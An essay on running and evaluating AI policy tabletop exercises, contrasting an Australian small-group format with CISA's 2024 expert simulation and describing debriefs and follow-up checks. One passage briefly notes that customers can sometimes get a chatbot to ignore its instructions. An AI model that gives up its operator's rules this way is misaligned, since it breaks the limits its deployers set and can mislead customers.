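Combining self-led and facilitator-led debriefs may work best. Rueda-Medina and colleagues divided 252 health students in Granada into three groups. Nursing students who answered written questions alone and then had a group discussion that combined both approaches rated their team's effectiveness at 15.6, compared with 13.9 for a self-led debrief and 13.7 for a facilitator-led one. Physiotherapy students showed a similar pattern, but occupational therapy students did not. All the scores were self-reported.

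Players in an AI exercise may leave believing whatever the adjudicator decided. Medical simulations mostly avoid this problem because instructors know how to treat a cardiac arrest and can correct a team that gets it wrong. In an AI exercise, someone who knows the subject should therefore explain which outcomes were well founded and which were guesses.

Whoever leads the debrief should avoid grading the players' performance. The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action* describes early reviews at the US Army's National Training Center, where a highly qualified officer told soldiers what they had done wrong. The reviews often became adversarial and did not produce the results the Army wanted.

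A sensible debrief for an AI exercise might last half an hour. For the first 15 minutes, the players could work through a printed sheet with the usual four questions: what did we expect to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what should we change? They could use a note-taker's record of the moves so they wouldn't have to rely on memory. QIC-WD reports that objective records generally make debriefs more effective. The facilitator and a specialist could then join the players to correct factual mistakes and explain the rulings.

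### An Australian exercise and an American one

The Australian government's National AI Centre has published an exercise, *Test your scenario* (2026), that needs hardly any AI expertise. Groups of three to five colleagues, one of whom acts as facilitator, spend an hour on one of three invented cases: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, or a grant application that contains inaccurate AI-generated claims. The facilitator introduces complications and asks for specifics. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it.

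The guide tells facilitators, who do not need to be senior or know the subject, to steer the group away from how the AI works. This makes sense when the aim is to find gaps in an organisation's procedures. For example, a company might discover that nobody handles complaints about its chatbot, and its own employees know that best.

But the group can't find out whether its technical solutions would work. If it decides to instruct the chatbot never to promise refunds, for example, nobody in the room may know that customers can sometimes get a chatbot to ignore its instructions. The organisation could keep the exercise as it is and have an engineer check the agreed actions the next day.

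The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took almost the opposite approach in 2024. It brought together more than 50 AI experts, including people from OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency, for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information to help CISA write a guide for handling such incidents.

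The exercise needed people from the organisations that would respond to a real incident, and five employees of one Australian firm could not have achieved any of what it did. A CISA official told Axios that it had helped the agency and companies work out whom to contact (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*). A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks said it had also identified possible new threats. The same CISA official told CyberScoop that part of the task was to agree on terms with companies new to this work.

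The American exercise was less suited to testing whether a company would promptly report an incident that made it look bad, because company representatives were sitting with competitors and the FBI. It also could not show whether companies without AI experts could follow the same procedures. CISA planned a second exercise with companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, which could help answer that.

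With 50 people and four hours, each person could speak for less than five minutes, even without opening remarks. A fact that only one of them knew could easily have gone unmentioned. The Australian format allows about 40 minutes of discussion for three to five people, or roughly 8 to 13 minutes each. An organiser who wants 50 specialists to exchange knowledge should put them in small groups for most of the day, with someone in each group recording new facts for the other groups.

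### Checking an exercise afterwards

Before play starts, each participant should privately write down what they expect the group to do, how likely they think it is, and why. For example, most players might give at least an 80% chance that the company will report a theft within a day. If the company then hides the theft for a week, the organiser has found something worth investigating, whereas an immediate report would mostly confirm what the players believed. Without a written record, many players may later think they expected the outcome all along.

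The organiser should then trace each conclusion in the draft report to its source, to keep the designers' assumptions apart from the players' choices.

| Draft conclusion | Source | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves can remain unnoticed for a week | The scenario | As an assumption |
| The company waited two days to tell the government | The players' choice | As what this group did |
| The government could not shut down the stolen copy | The adjudicator's ruling | As the adjudicator's opinion, with reasons |
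| The company's emergency plan has no contact at the FBI | A player's knowledge of the real plan | As a fact, after checking the plan |

Another group should play the same exercise before anyone draws general conclusions from the players' choices. If groups were equally likely to report a theft or hide it, three groups would all make the same choice by chance one time in four, and five groups would one time in 16. At least one session should have a different facilitator, since the same person might steer every group in the same direction.

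An organiser can also use repeated sessions to test whether facilitators are worth their cost. The briefings could give each player two facts that nobody else has, and a note-taker could count how many come up in the discussion. If the organiser randomly gives half the groups a facilitator and the other half a printed guide, the counts will show whether the facilitator draws out more information. A few sessions would reveal only a large difference, but the count is a better measure than asking participants whether they liked the facilitator.

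The organiser's most important check is to ask, a few months later, what has changed. The National AI Centre makes this easier by having each group choose one to three actions it could realistically make progress on in that time, and make someone accountable for each. If a ministry agreed to add an AI specialist to its emergency team and still hasn't done so by then, the exercise has probably had little effect on its preparations.

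The ministry's changes may not have improved its plan, and it might have made them anyway after reading the news. A sponsor with ten departments could randomly choose five to play in March, have the other five play in October, and compare all ten plans in September. An independent reviewer who doesn't know which departments have played could judge whether the plans have improved.

Organisers of AI exercises seem to have published little evidence of this kind. The designers of Intelligence Rising have announced a study of their participants, which could be more informative than the facilitators' recollections, especially if it covers what participants did differently at work.
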